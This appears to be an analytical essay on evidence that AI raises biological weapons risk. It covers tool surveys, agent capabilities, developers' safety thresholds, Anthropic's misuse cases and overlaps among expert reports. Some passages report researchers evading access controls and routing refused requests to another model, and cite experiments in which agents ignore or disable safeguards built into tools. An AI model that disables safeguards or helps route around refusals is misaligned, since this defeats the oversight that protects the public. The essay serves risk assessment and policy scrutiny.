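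The researchers chose 57 state-of-the-art tools for detailed assessment. They rated each tool's maturity, availability and capabilities for misuse, but did not publish the tools' names, according to the *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they marked 13 tools "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for case-by-case follow-up.

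This is the source of two figures in the 2026 International Report. Bengio and colleagues write that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential (13 of 57), and that 61.5% of these were fully open source, which corresponds to eight tools. The decimal place is misleading with so few tools, because the second figure would have been about 54% or 69% if the developer of one of the 13 had chosen differently about access.

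The 23% also cannot be applied to biological tools in general, because the researchers deliberately picked leading ones. The 13 tools are about 1% of the 1,107, but the true share could be well above that, because nobody rated the other 1,050 in the same detail. The ratings are also expert judgements: "Red" means that a tool's capabilities worried the assessors, and no trial has shown that such a tool would help anyone make a weapon.

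Bengio and colleagues attribute the high ratings to both dangerous capabilities and accessibility. If openness made a "Red" rating more likely, it is unsurprising that most "Red" tools were open. The index also found no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and how easy it was to get, a more informative result that the International Report leaves out. Developers did not seem to be restricting the more dangerous tools more than the others.

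The third figure in the International Report, that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguard, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov gave the figure as "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models. The safeguards they counted included removing dangerous data before training, evaluating risks, refusing certain requests and limiting access. They also noted that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards, which Bengio and colleagues omit.

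A newer survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, gives a similar total. It used language models to search papers and extract details of 1,196 models, and found documented safeguards for 3.2%. More than half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models. Without those, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models.

| Survey | Models covered | Main findings |
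|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Index, 2025 | 57 leading tools, chosen from 1,107 | 13 of high concern, 8 of them fully open source |
| Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025 | More than 360 | Fewer than 3% with any safeguard |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1,196, released since September 2024 | 3.2% with documented safeguards, or 1.4% without leading language models |

The newer survey may miss some safeguards. Staff checked every entry where the software found a safeguard, which would remove false reports, but they fully reviewed only 72 models by hand. If the software overlooked a safeguard in any other model, probably nobody noticed. The survey also covers only safeguards that developers documented, and Epoch AI did not assess whether they worked.

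Many biological models have little obvious connection with weapons, so a low percentage with safeguards is less alarming than it sounds. A tool that helps to find a drug for high blood pressure may not need the same protection as one that predicts how a virus will evolve. The share of "Red" tools with effective safeguards would be more relevant, but none of these surveys reports it.

The newer survey also casts doubt on a statement in the International Report's key information box that most biological AI tools are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the finished model. Epoch AI found open weights for about 23% of the models it surveyed, although 58% came with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data. In the index, 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component, but that component may be only code or data. It would have been safer for the International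 Report to say that most tools are at least partly open.

Restricting access can also delay useful research. The National Academies committee heard from vaccine researchers who wanted to use AlphaFold 3 for work on mpox. The tool's developers had planned to block designs involving certain viruses, and the researchers waited several weeks for permission.

The surveys go out of date quickly. RAND is developing an observatory that would rate new tools as they appear and warn governments about worrying ones. This is close to the continuous monitoring that the committee's if-then approach requires.

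### Agents that operate the tools

Many advanced biological tools are hard to use because someone has to choose the right one, prepare the data, often write some code and interpret the output. AI agents can increasingly do parts of this work. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wrote in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had already made computational biology more accessible. Researchers can describe what they want, and the agent writes, runs and corrects the code. NTI also heard in interviews that the models' safeguards often block legitimate work.

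The most direct evidence comes from a RAND paper, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). It found that agents could perform initial interactions with biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs, but it did not measure uplift. The paper recommended targeted tests of whether agents can design things with the tools. The AI Security Institute's tests, in which models left plasmid designs unfinished, suggest that this is a much harder task.

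The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from 31 July 2026, draws on experts from AI companies and elsewhere. It describes two ways agents could increase the danger. They could lower barriers by choosing, explaining and running existing tools for people who lack the training, which would require no advance in biology. They could also raise the "ceiling of harm" by helping skilled groups combine several tools and explore designs that would otherwise be impractical.

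The forum adds that AI agents might help people reproduce some functions of restricted tools from published research, which would make limiting access to those tools less protective than it is now. It also cites recent experiments suggesting that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. The few biological models with safeguards could therefore be less well protected than the surveys imply.

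Most of this is informed speculation. The Frontier Model Forum calls its concerns preliminary and expects agents to coordinate several advanced tools across whole projects "in the near future". Its brief relies on the RAND study to show that agents can already choose and operate tools, so it adds no independent evidence on that point.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that the effect of easier access on overall risk was unclear, particularly for novices compared with experts. Five months later, the forum still listed the effects of agents' autonomy and tool access among the topics needing research. It wants developers to test agents and biological tools together, since the combination may have abilities that neither has alone.

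The earlier assessments were not set up to do this, because most concentrated on either biological tools or language models. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by one of the index's creators, describes the tools as "a different threat surface" from language models. An uplift trial could give novices and trained biologists the same harmless design task and the same tools, and give half of each group an AI agent as well. None of the four bodies appears to have reported such a trial.

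## Developers' safety decisions and reported misuse

Because there were so few trials, the International Report also used AI companies' decisions about their own models as evidence. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra protections against misuse for weapons, and the report made those decisions one of its main findings on biology. They are better evidence of the companies' tests and caution than of the danger. In September 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of evidence, five cases in which working scientists had used its models for research that could support biological weapons.

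### Three companies and their thresholds

Anthropic acted first, applying stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety policy called for these protections once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the first Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report*, Anthropic had not determined that the model crossed this threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would show that it did. The protections combined tighter security against theft of the model with limits on what users could do with it. A later Anthropic risk report lists real-time filters, after-the-fact monitoring, access controls and rewards for people who find weaknesses.

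OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and in August with GPT-5. Its policy required "High capability" safeguards for a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed baseline keeps the standard from weakening as chatbots improve, but it also means that a model can cross the threshold while adding little to what people can already get from other current models. OpenAI could not rule out that its two models would help novices in this way, but had no definitive evidence that they would.

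Google DeepMind used an earlier trigger, an early warning set below the critical level in its policy. A model at the critical level would give people with limited resources serious help towards large-scale harm. The company judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to count as an early warning sign, so it restricted the model further before release.

The second Key Update described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as unable to rule out misuse. This is a fair summary, but the companies ran different tests and got different results. Anthropic and OpenAI were unsure whether their models had reached a threshold, while Google DeepMind's model had reached a level that the company had deliberately set low.

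### How the decisions became a lead finding

The first Key Update opens with five highlights. The only one about weapons is that improving capabilities "prompted stronger safeguards from developers as a precautionary measure". The highlights do not describe the evidence behind those precautions. The update mentions the developers' decisions again at the start of the chapter on risks and at the end of the passage on biology. The 2026 edition gives the decisions similar prominence, putting them in its list of key developments and its executive summary.

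Bengio's team had good reasons to report the three decisions, because they were new and easy to confirm, and governments would want to know that companies were restricting their own products. But counting a decision as further evidence would count the tests behind it twice, since some of the documents cited for the decisions also support the update's statement that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons. Every source cited for the decisions has the asterisk that the team uses to mark sources written by AI companies.

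### What a precaution shows

A company's decision to add safeguards is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous if the company takes precautions readily. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help a novice, and that the company would add safeguards 95% of the time if the model could. If the company is very cautious and would also add them 70% of the time when the model could not, news of the safeguards should raise the reader's estimate only to about 25%. If the company would add unnecessary safeguards only 20% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 54%.

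These figures are invented, but the three companies were probably closer to the cautious case. Anthropic added protections even though the result of its planning trial was below the threshold for concern it had set in advance. Google DeepMind responded to a warning designed to go off early. Their decisions are therefore good evidence that the tests left room for doubt, but they only weakly support the conclusion that the models could do what the companies feared.

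Models without such safeguards may be just as capable. Their developers may have announced nothing because they set a higher threshold or have no policy at all.

A defender of the reports could reply that companies know more than they publish, because they test versions of their models without safeguards and keep the most sensitive results private. Restrictions can also drive customers away, since filters sometimes block legitimate research. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, the developer of a platform for scientists found that its customers disliked Claude's refusals, so it sent the refused requests to a competitor's model.

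This reply is somewhat persuasive, since a company would be unlikely to accept such costs over a danger its staff thought imaginary. But the costs in 2025 were probably modest. Anthropic describes the restrictions on Opus 4 as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks related to weapons, so most customers would never have noticed them. A reputation for caution also has commercial value, and a company can reasonably accept a small cost to guard against a disaster it considers unlikely. Outsiders cannot give the unpublished results much weight without seeing them.

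The companies' tests could also miss real dangers. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. They think assessors rely too much on poor benchmarks and on the idea that weapons require tacit knowledge. They cite as a counterexample a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work, but we don't know how many others tried and failed, and skill in chemistry may not carry over to growing viruses. Still, if Brent and McKelvey are right about the tests, the lack of special safeguards on earlier models was poor evidence that those models were safe.

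Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the 2025 safeguards as mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic writes that its tests "clearly showed" that Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance about its newest models, so it restricted a much wider range of biological questions on Claude Fable 5, "out of an abundance of caution". In both years, Anthropic acted because it could not rule out serious help, for novices in 2025 and also for experts by 2026, rather than because it had demonstrated that its models could provide it.

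### Real cases up to early 2026

The reports published up to February 2026 describe no case of anyone using AI to work towards a biological weapon. This was only weak evidence that no misuse was happening, because Bengio's team could review only what had been published. AI companies are the ones who can see how people use their models, and Anthropic knew of no company that had publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

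### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic released its account on 10 September 2026 in a report on all kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The biological cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how the chikungunya virus spreads and escapes immunity | Edited research documents, after the first requests failed | Blocked help with a grant application |
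| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, escape immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block the work, which focused on weakening a virus |
| Venoms as a source of new medicines | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and software to improve them | Left the work largely unimpeded |
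| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Helped with several projects and with progress reports | Left the work largely unimpeded |

Anthropic did not stop all this, although news headlines gave that impression. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) is typical, and its main example is the chikungunya grant application, the case that fits the headline best. Even in that case, the platform's operator was back within days of Anthropic banning the accounts in May, and Claude later helped edit documents from the same research. In the two toxin cases, the filter worked as Anthropic intended, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

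Anthropic describes the people involved as "working scientists" and does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries. Some had links to state or military research, and Anthropic traced users in several of the cases to regions where it does not offer its services. Its formal reason for banning the accounts in the two toxin cases was that they broke its rules on location, not its rules on biology.

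Some of the coverage was more alarming than Anthropic's own account. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, wrote of "several potential plots", though he also reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic did not claim. Anthropic wrote that the cases were evidence of state-linked researchers repeatedly getting round its access controls to do work with both peaceful and harmful uses, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

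### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside Anthropic and the partners it informed can examine the conversations, so readers have to rely on how Anthropic selected and interpreted them. Because it chose the most notable cases, they cannot show how common such use is. Anthropic does report that in 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, its staff found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

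The disclosure also cannot show uplift, because it does not compare the scientists' work with what they would have done without Claude. Anthropic estimated that the help in the bird flu case was limited and mainly clerical. The help in the orthopoxvirus case seems more substantial, since Claude wrote the central hypothesis and the experimental design as well as the text, though a good scientist could have written a proposal without it. If a project takes three years and the proposal would normally take a month, cutting that month to an hour shortens the project by less than 3%. The help would matter much more if Claude's experiments were better than the ones the scientists would have chosen, but Anthropic gives no evidence on whether they were.

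It is also uncertain how far the laboratory work had gone. Anthropic inferred from the bird flu group's data labels that the group probably had physical samples, and from the documents Claude edited that the chikungunya project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Both inferences are plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm them.

Intent is the hardest thing to judge. Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests tend to come from unsophisticated people, while capable groups make their work look harmless. It gives the example of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. The history is relevant, but if a hidden weapons programme would also look harmless, the content of conversations alone can hardly clear anyone. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague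 in progress reports, which could indicate concealment or ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

Anthropic has its own interests here. It already favours the policy it recommends, which is that companies offer advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, and ABC News noted that it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. But parts of the account are embarrassing to the company, such as its admission that Claude wrote much of the code the scientists' platform used to redirect refused requests. A document written only to impress customers would probably have left that out.

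### Official statements in autumn 2026

On 13 October Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. According to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026), he said his greatest worry about AI misuse was that it could change the stakes on existing or new biological weapons, but that this had not happened yet. He also said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but he did not connect those cases with biology.

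The warning deserves some weight because McCallum, as head of MI5, sees intelligence that none of the four expert bodies could use. But he published none of it, and his remarks are consistent with both serious concern and very little evidence. In the same speech he announced a centre to assess AI threats, with staff from the AI Security Institute and other agencies, and said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities". This suggests the government did not think its view was settled.

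Eleven days later, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. Like the companies' safeguards, this spending shows serious concern about a possible attack, but it would make sense even if officials thought one unlikely.

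The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress updated on 16 November, is more restrained than much of the press. It repeats Anthropic's statement that the users were working scientists and that the company did not claim they intended harm. It also cautions that biological designs generated by AI may not work and may pose no risk. It is misleading where it says that the users bypassed safeguards related to biosafety and biosecurity, because in three of the five cases the biological filter had not blocked them. Those users mainly bypassed the limit on where people may use Claude. The briefing summarises published material, so it is not a second source for the cases.

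### Why it matters that the users were scientists

Most of the reports' conclusions about chatbots concern novices, as do Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 thresholds. The scientists in Anthropic's cases were already experts, so their use of Claude is not evidence for or against the United Nations panel's statement that AI is lowering the "expertise threshold".

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, thinks that well-resourced groups and states are the more immediate concern. She told the Guardian, in comments that Constantin quotes, that for them AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". Her view fits the five cases better than the idea of a beginner following a chatbot's instructions, though the cases cannot show how much AI amplifies expertise.

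One of the main reasons for reassurance in the reports is also weaker for trained scientists. A virologist at a state laboratory already has the equipment, materials and practical skill that novices lack, so useful advice is more likely to affect the outcome. But the virologist needs less advice and can ask colleagues, and there are far fewer virologists than novices.

Safeguards designed for novices are a poor fit for scientists. A filter can look for questions about known weapons, but a scientist's questions usually resemble ordinary research because most of them are. The first Key Update had already warned that users could get past many safeguards by claiming a legitimate scientific purpose. In Anthropic's cases, that claim may well have been true. Controls on materials have a similar problem. The Congressional Research Service describes a US policy of 5 November that requires recipients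 of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers. A scientist at a recognised institution is among the customers most likely to pass such a check, and the requirement does not cover foreign laboratories without US funding.

Of the four bodies, the National Academies committee came closest to assessing this kind of use, because it asked what biological design tools make possible rather than whether beginners could use them. Its finding on toxin design is relevant to two of the five cases, but in both the scientists used a general chatbot to build and run their design software, and the committee's study did not cover general chatbots.

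## How much the agreement between the reports counts

Four expert bodies took the possibility of AI-assisted biological weapons seriously, which is more persuasive than if only one had. Their agreement counts for less the more they relied on the same studies and people. If two committees draw the same conclusion from the same trial, a flaw in the trial misleads both.

If n estimates are equally reliable and every pair has a correlation of r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Four reports count as four if they are independent, but as only 4 / 2.5, or 1.6, if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation between these reports, so the formula can't give a figure for them, but it shows how quickly overlap reduces the value of each extra report.

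The bodies also answered different questions. Only Bengio's team and the AI Security Institute reported that models match experts on tests, and only Bengio's team and the National Academies committee discussed the practical barriers to making a weapon. Bengio's team, the institute and the United Nations panel agreed about help to novices, so none of the three claims has the support of all four bodies.

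### Three claims traced to their sources

In the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues cite six documents that bear on expert-level test scores. Four are reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on their own models. The others are the paper on the Virology Capabilities Test and Lennart Justen's comparison of models on several biology tests. The six overlap because OpenAI and Google both used a version of the virology test, and Justen co-authored it. The first Key Update had already cited the "94%" result from the virology paper, so its appearance in both publications should be counted as one finding.

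The AI Security Institute's separate question sets also showed an AI lead, which makes this the best supported of the three claims. But those sets also consist mainly of written questions, so the agreement cannot rule out that such questions favour models over people.

Much less evidence supports the claim that AI helps novices more than the internet does. Of the three trials with human participants that Bengio and colleagues cite, only Anthropic's found a substantial benefit. Their statement that AI can give "substantially more" help relies on that trial, the virology test and OpenAI's system card for its o1 model. They present this as a change since January 2025, although OpenAI published the o1 card in December 2024.

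Later trials by the AI Security Institute and by Zhang and colleagues added two positive results on written tasks. Zhang's team included SecureBio staff and used the virology test, so its trial was not entirely separate from the earlier work. The institute's trial is more independent, but it has the fewest published details. The United Nations panel names no studies, so it adds no further results.

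Bengio and colleagues cite three works for the view that barriers remain, none of which is a trial: *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin and colleagues; *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book on expertise and organisation in weapons programmes; and a 2014 article by James Revill and Catherine Jefferson on tacit knowledge. The National Academies committee reached a similar view about physical production through its own analysis, which Bengio's team does not cite in the chapter. The two groups probably worked separately on this point, though both may have taken the view from earlier biosecurity specialists.

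| Claim | Sources in the 2026 chapter | What they amount to | Marked as industry | Evidence from another body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models match experts on tests | Four company reports, the virology test paper, Justen's comparison | Several tests, with one virology test recurring | 4 of 6 | AI Security Institute's question sets |
| AI helps novices more than the internet does | Trials by Anthropic, RAND and OpenAI | One substantial benefit, two results with no clear benefit | 2 of 3 | AI Security Institute's protocol trial |
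| Practical barriers remain | Peppin and colleagues, two works from 2014 | One review and two older works, no trials | 0 of 3 | National Academies' analysis |

### What the asterisk shows

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside a reference if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. About 18 of the roughly 80 references in the chapter on biological and chemical risks have an asterisk. The share is higher among the sources that matter most for uplift, which are the three trials, the virology test and the o1 card. Three of these five have an asterisk.

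The two without an asterisk are RAND's trial, which found no clear benefit, and the virology test, in which nobody used AI. So none of the trials the chapter cites from outside the AI companies found that people did better with AI. The first Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* relied on companies just as heavily, since all five sources for its account of how AI could help someone obtain a pathogen or troubleshoot laboratory work have an asterisk.

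The asterisk is a useful warning, but a source without one may still have ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's members are AI companies, yet its publications have no asterisk, presumably because it is a non-profit. The rule also does not cover funding, so the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would probably go unmarked, although the forum helped pay for it.

The writers also apply the rule unevenly. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues leave the *Nature* papers on AlphaFold unmarked, although most of the authors worked at Google DeepMind. An Anthropic post about its security testing team has an asterisk in that edition but not in the first Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report*. The rule itself changed slightly, from at least half of a preprint's authors in October 2025 to more than half of any paper's authors by February 2026. None of this changes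 the count for the uplift trials.

An asterisk also doesn't show which way a source might be biased. A company might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or emphasise it to make its product seem powerful and its precautions responsible. The trials by OpenAI and Anthropic both have asterisks, but their results differ, with OpenAI's finding no significant effect.

### Shared people and money

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International Report, for which he has "ultimate responsibility", and co-chairs the United Nations panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The 2026 edition of the report lists three other members of the panel as authors: Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran. Another member, Hoda Heidari, helped write the first edition. Both groups use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early and waiting too long for proof.

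The other 35 members of the United Nations panel are not on either author list, and they could have objected to a conclusion they thought wrong. But biology takes up very little of the panel's report, which covers subjects from languages to elections, and most members are not biosecurity specialists. They may well have relied on the few colleagues who had already worked on the subject. The panel's agreement with the International Report is therefore better evidence that a wide group of scientists finds the view acceptable than that a second group has checked it.

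The AI Security Institute's connection to the report by Bengio and colleagues is mostly administrative. The institute employs nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the report, and its parent department in the British government published it. No one on the writing team lists the institute as an employer, and the team did not draw on the trends report, so the institute's experiments count as separate evidence.

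Some contributors to the 2026 edition also produced evidence in it. Richard Moulange, one of the writers, co-wrote the Global Risk Index of biological tools. Nicole Wheeler, another writer, co-wrote several of the cited papers on safeguards for biological design and DNA orders. Jasper Götting and Seth Donoughe, who co-wrote the virology test, reviewed the edition informally. The organisations that commented on it include Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND, which ran the three uplift trials, and Deloitte, which graded Anthropic's trial.

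This is hard to avoid in a small field, and these reviewers were well placed to catch factual mistakes. They were less likely to object that the writers had given their own studies too much weight. Funding also overlaps. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has supported RAND's work on AI, SecureBio, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. Shared funding may influence which questions researchers study, though it does not make their results wrong.

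There are safeguards against a few people controlling the conclusions. The International Report gave its writers the final say after outside review, so no company or government that commented on a draft could veto a sentence. The report also states that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or any government.

That disclaimer avoids attributing a passage to advisers who disagree with it, but it also means readers cannot assume that all of the "over 100" experts who guided the report support each claim. An adviser on labour markets, for example, may have had no opinion on virology. The same caution applies to the United Nations panel's "broad consensus". Neither group publishes a record of who disagreed, or on what.

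### The sceptical case

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues made the best-known case for doubting claims that AI increases biological risk. They argued that such claims need a clear threat model, meaning an account of who would do what and where AI would help, and a sound way to test it. In their view, most research on chatbots and biological tools lacked one or both. They did not claim that future systems would be safe.

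Three of the 13 authors, Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, were in the writing group for the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues also list all three as authors in the January 2025 edition, so they were not added in 2026 to balance the team. Their presence makes it less likely that the team overlooked the sceptical case, but because of the disclaimer, readers can't tell whether the three agreed with the chapter on biology.

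The sceptics had commercial ties too. The paper's first and last authors worked at Cohere, which sells language models and might benefit from a finding of low risk. The paper has no asterisk, presumably because at most half of its authors worked for AI companies.

The first Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* cites only the paper by Peppin and colleagues when it says there is "significant debate" about whether current AI would substantially help realistic attackers. The update also criticizes many studies for lacking peer review or independent replication. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite the same paper on three points: practical barriers still matter, earlier uplift trials had weak samples and soon became outdated, and nobody knows how much chat interfaces make biological tools easier to use. They also accept that tests of single tools may not reflect a whole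 weapons project. They do not adopt the paper's most reassuring conclusion, that the available studies did not suggest an immediate risk.

One of the cited papers, written in 2024, can support criticism of the samples in the RAND and OpenAI trials, but it predates the improvements in models in 2025. The writers' own chart of rising test scores is better support for the claim that the trials are outdated.

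Later research answered some of the objections. Peppin and colleagues wanted evidence that AI adds something to what people can already find online. Both the AI Security Institute and Zhang and colleagues supplied such evidence for written tasks. The bacteriophage study made the concern about biological tools less speculative.

The sceptics did better on laboratory work. They doubted that access to information would be enough, and the 2025 trial with 153 novices found no clear increase in the number who finished the core tasks. The objection about threat models also stands, because no published trial has followed people from the first idea through acquisition, production and use, and it would be dangerous to run one. Researchers have not fully dealt with the complaint about transparency either, because Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have left gaps in what they published about their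 trials.

Overall, the evidence since 2024 has weakened the argument that AI adds little to what people can find online, but has done much less to weaken the argument that finding information is only part of the problem.

### Numbers instead of agreed wording

A committee can usually find wording that all its members accept. For example, members who think AI's effect on the risk is trivial and members who think AI increases the risk tenfold can all agree that there is "substantial uncertainty" about the size of the increase. Asking each expert for a probability reveals such differences.

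*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. It fell back to about 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

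The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is a fivefold increase. If the annual chance stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic in that time would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher rate. These figures cover accidents as well as attacks, so they are not estimates of the chance of an attack alone.

Most respondents expected AI to reach that score in 2030 or later, but SecureBio, which worked with the institute, found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Many respondents had probably imagined a world in which AI and biotechnology were much more advanced in general, and attributed part of the extra risk to that. If so, the 1.5% figure is not a measure of how much danger o3 added, even though the experts' answers, taken literally, implied that the risk had risen fivefold before the survey was published.

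The numbers have other weaknesses. A median does not show how far individual experts disagreed, and people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart. Events will not soon show which estimate is right, either. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, there would be a 97% chance of a decade without such an epidemic. At 1.5% a year, the chance would still be 86%, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Experts who have read the same few studies can also share the same mistakes, both in written judgements and in numerical estimates.

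The survey is still useful because it shows what many specialists thought was at stake, and because its mistaken forecast about the virology test is on record. Bengio and colleagues used other work by the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2026 edition's forecasts of AI progress, but they did not cite this survey in the chapter on biology. The first Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* did quote a numerical forecast, in which the British government said with 95–100% confidence that AI would make cyberattacks more effective by 2027, but it gave no such figure for biology. If the writers published each contributor's estimate beside the agreed text, readers could see whether the experts differed by a factor of two or a factor of 100.
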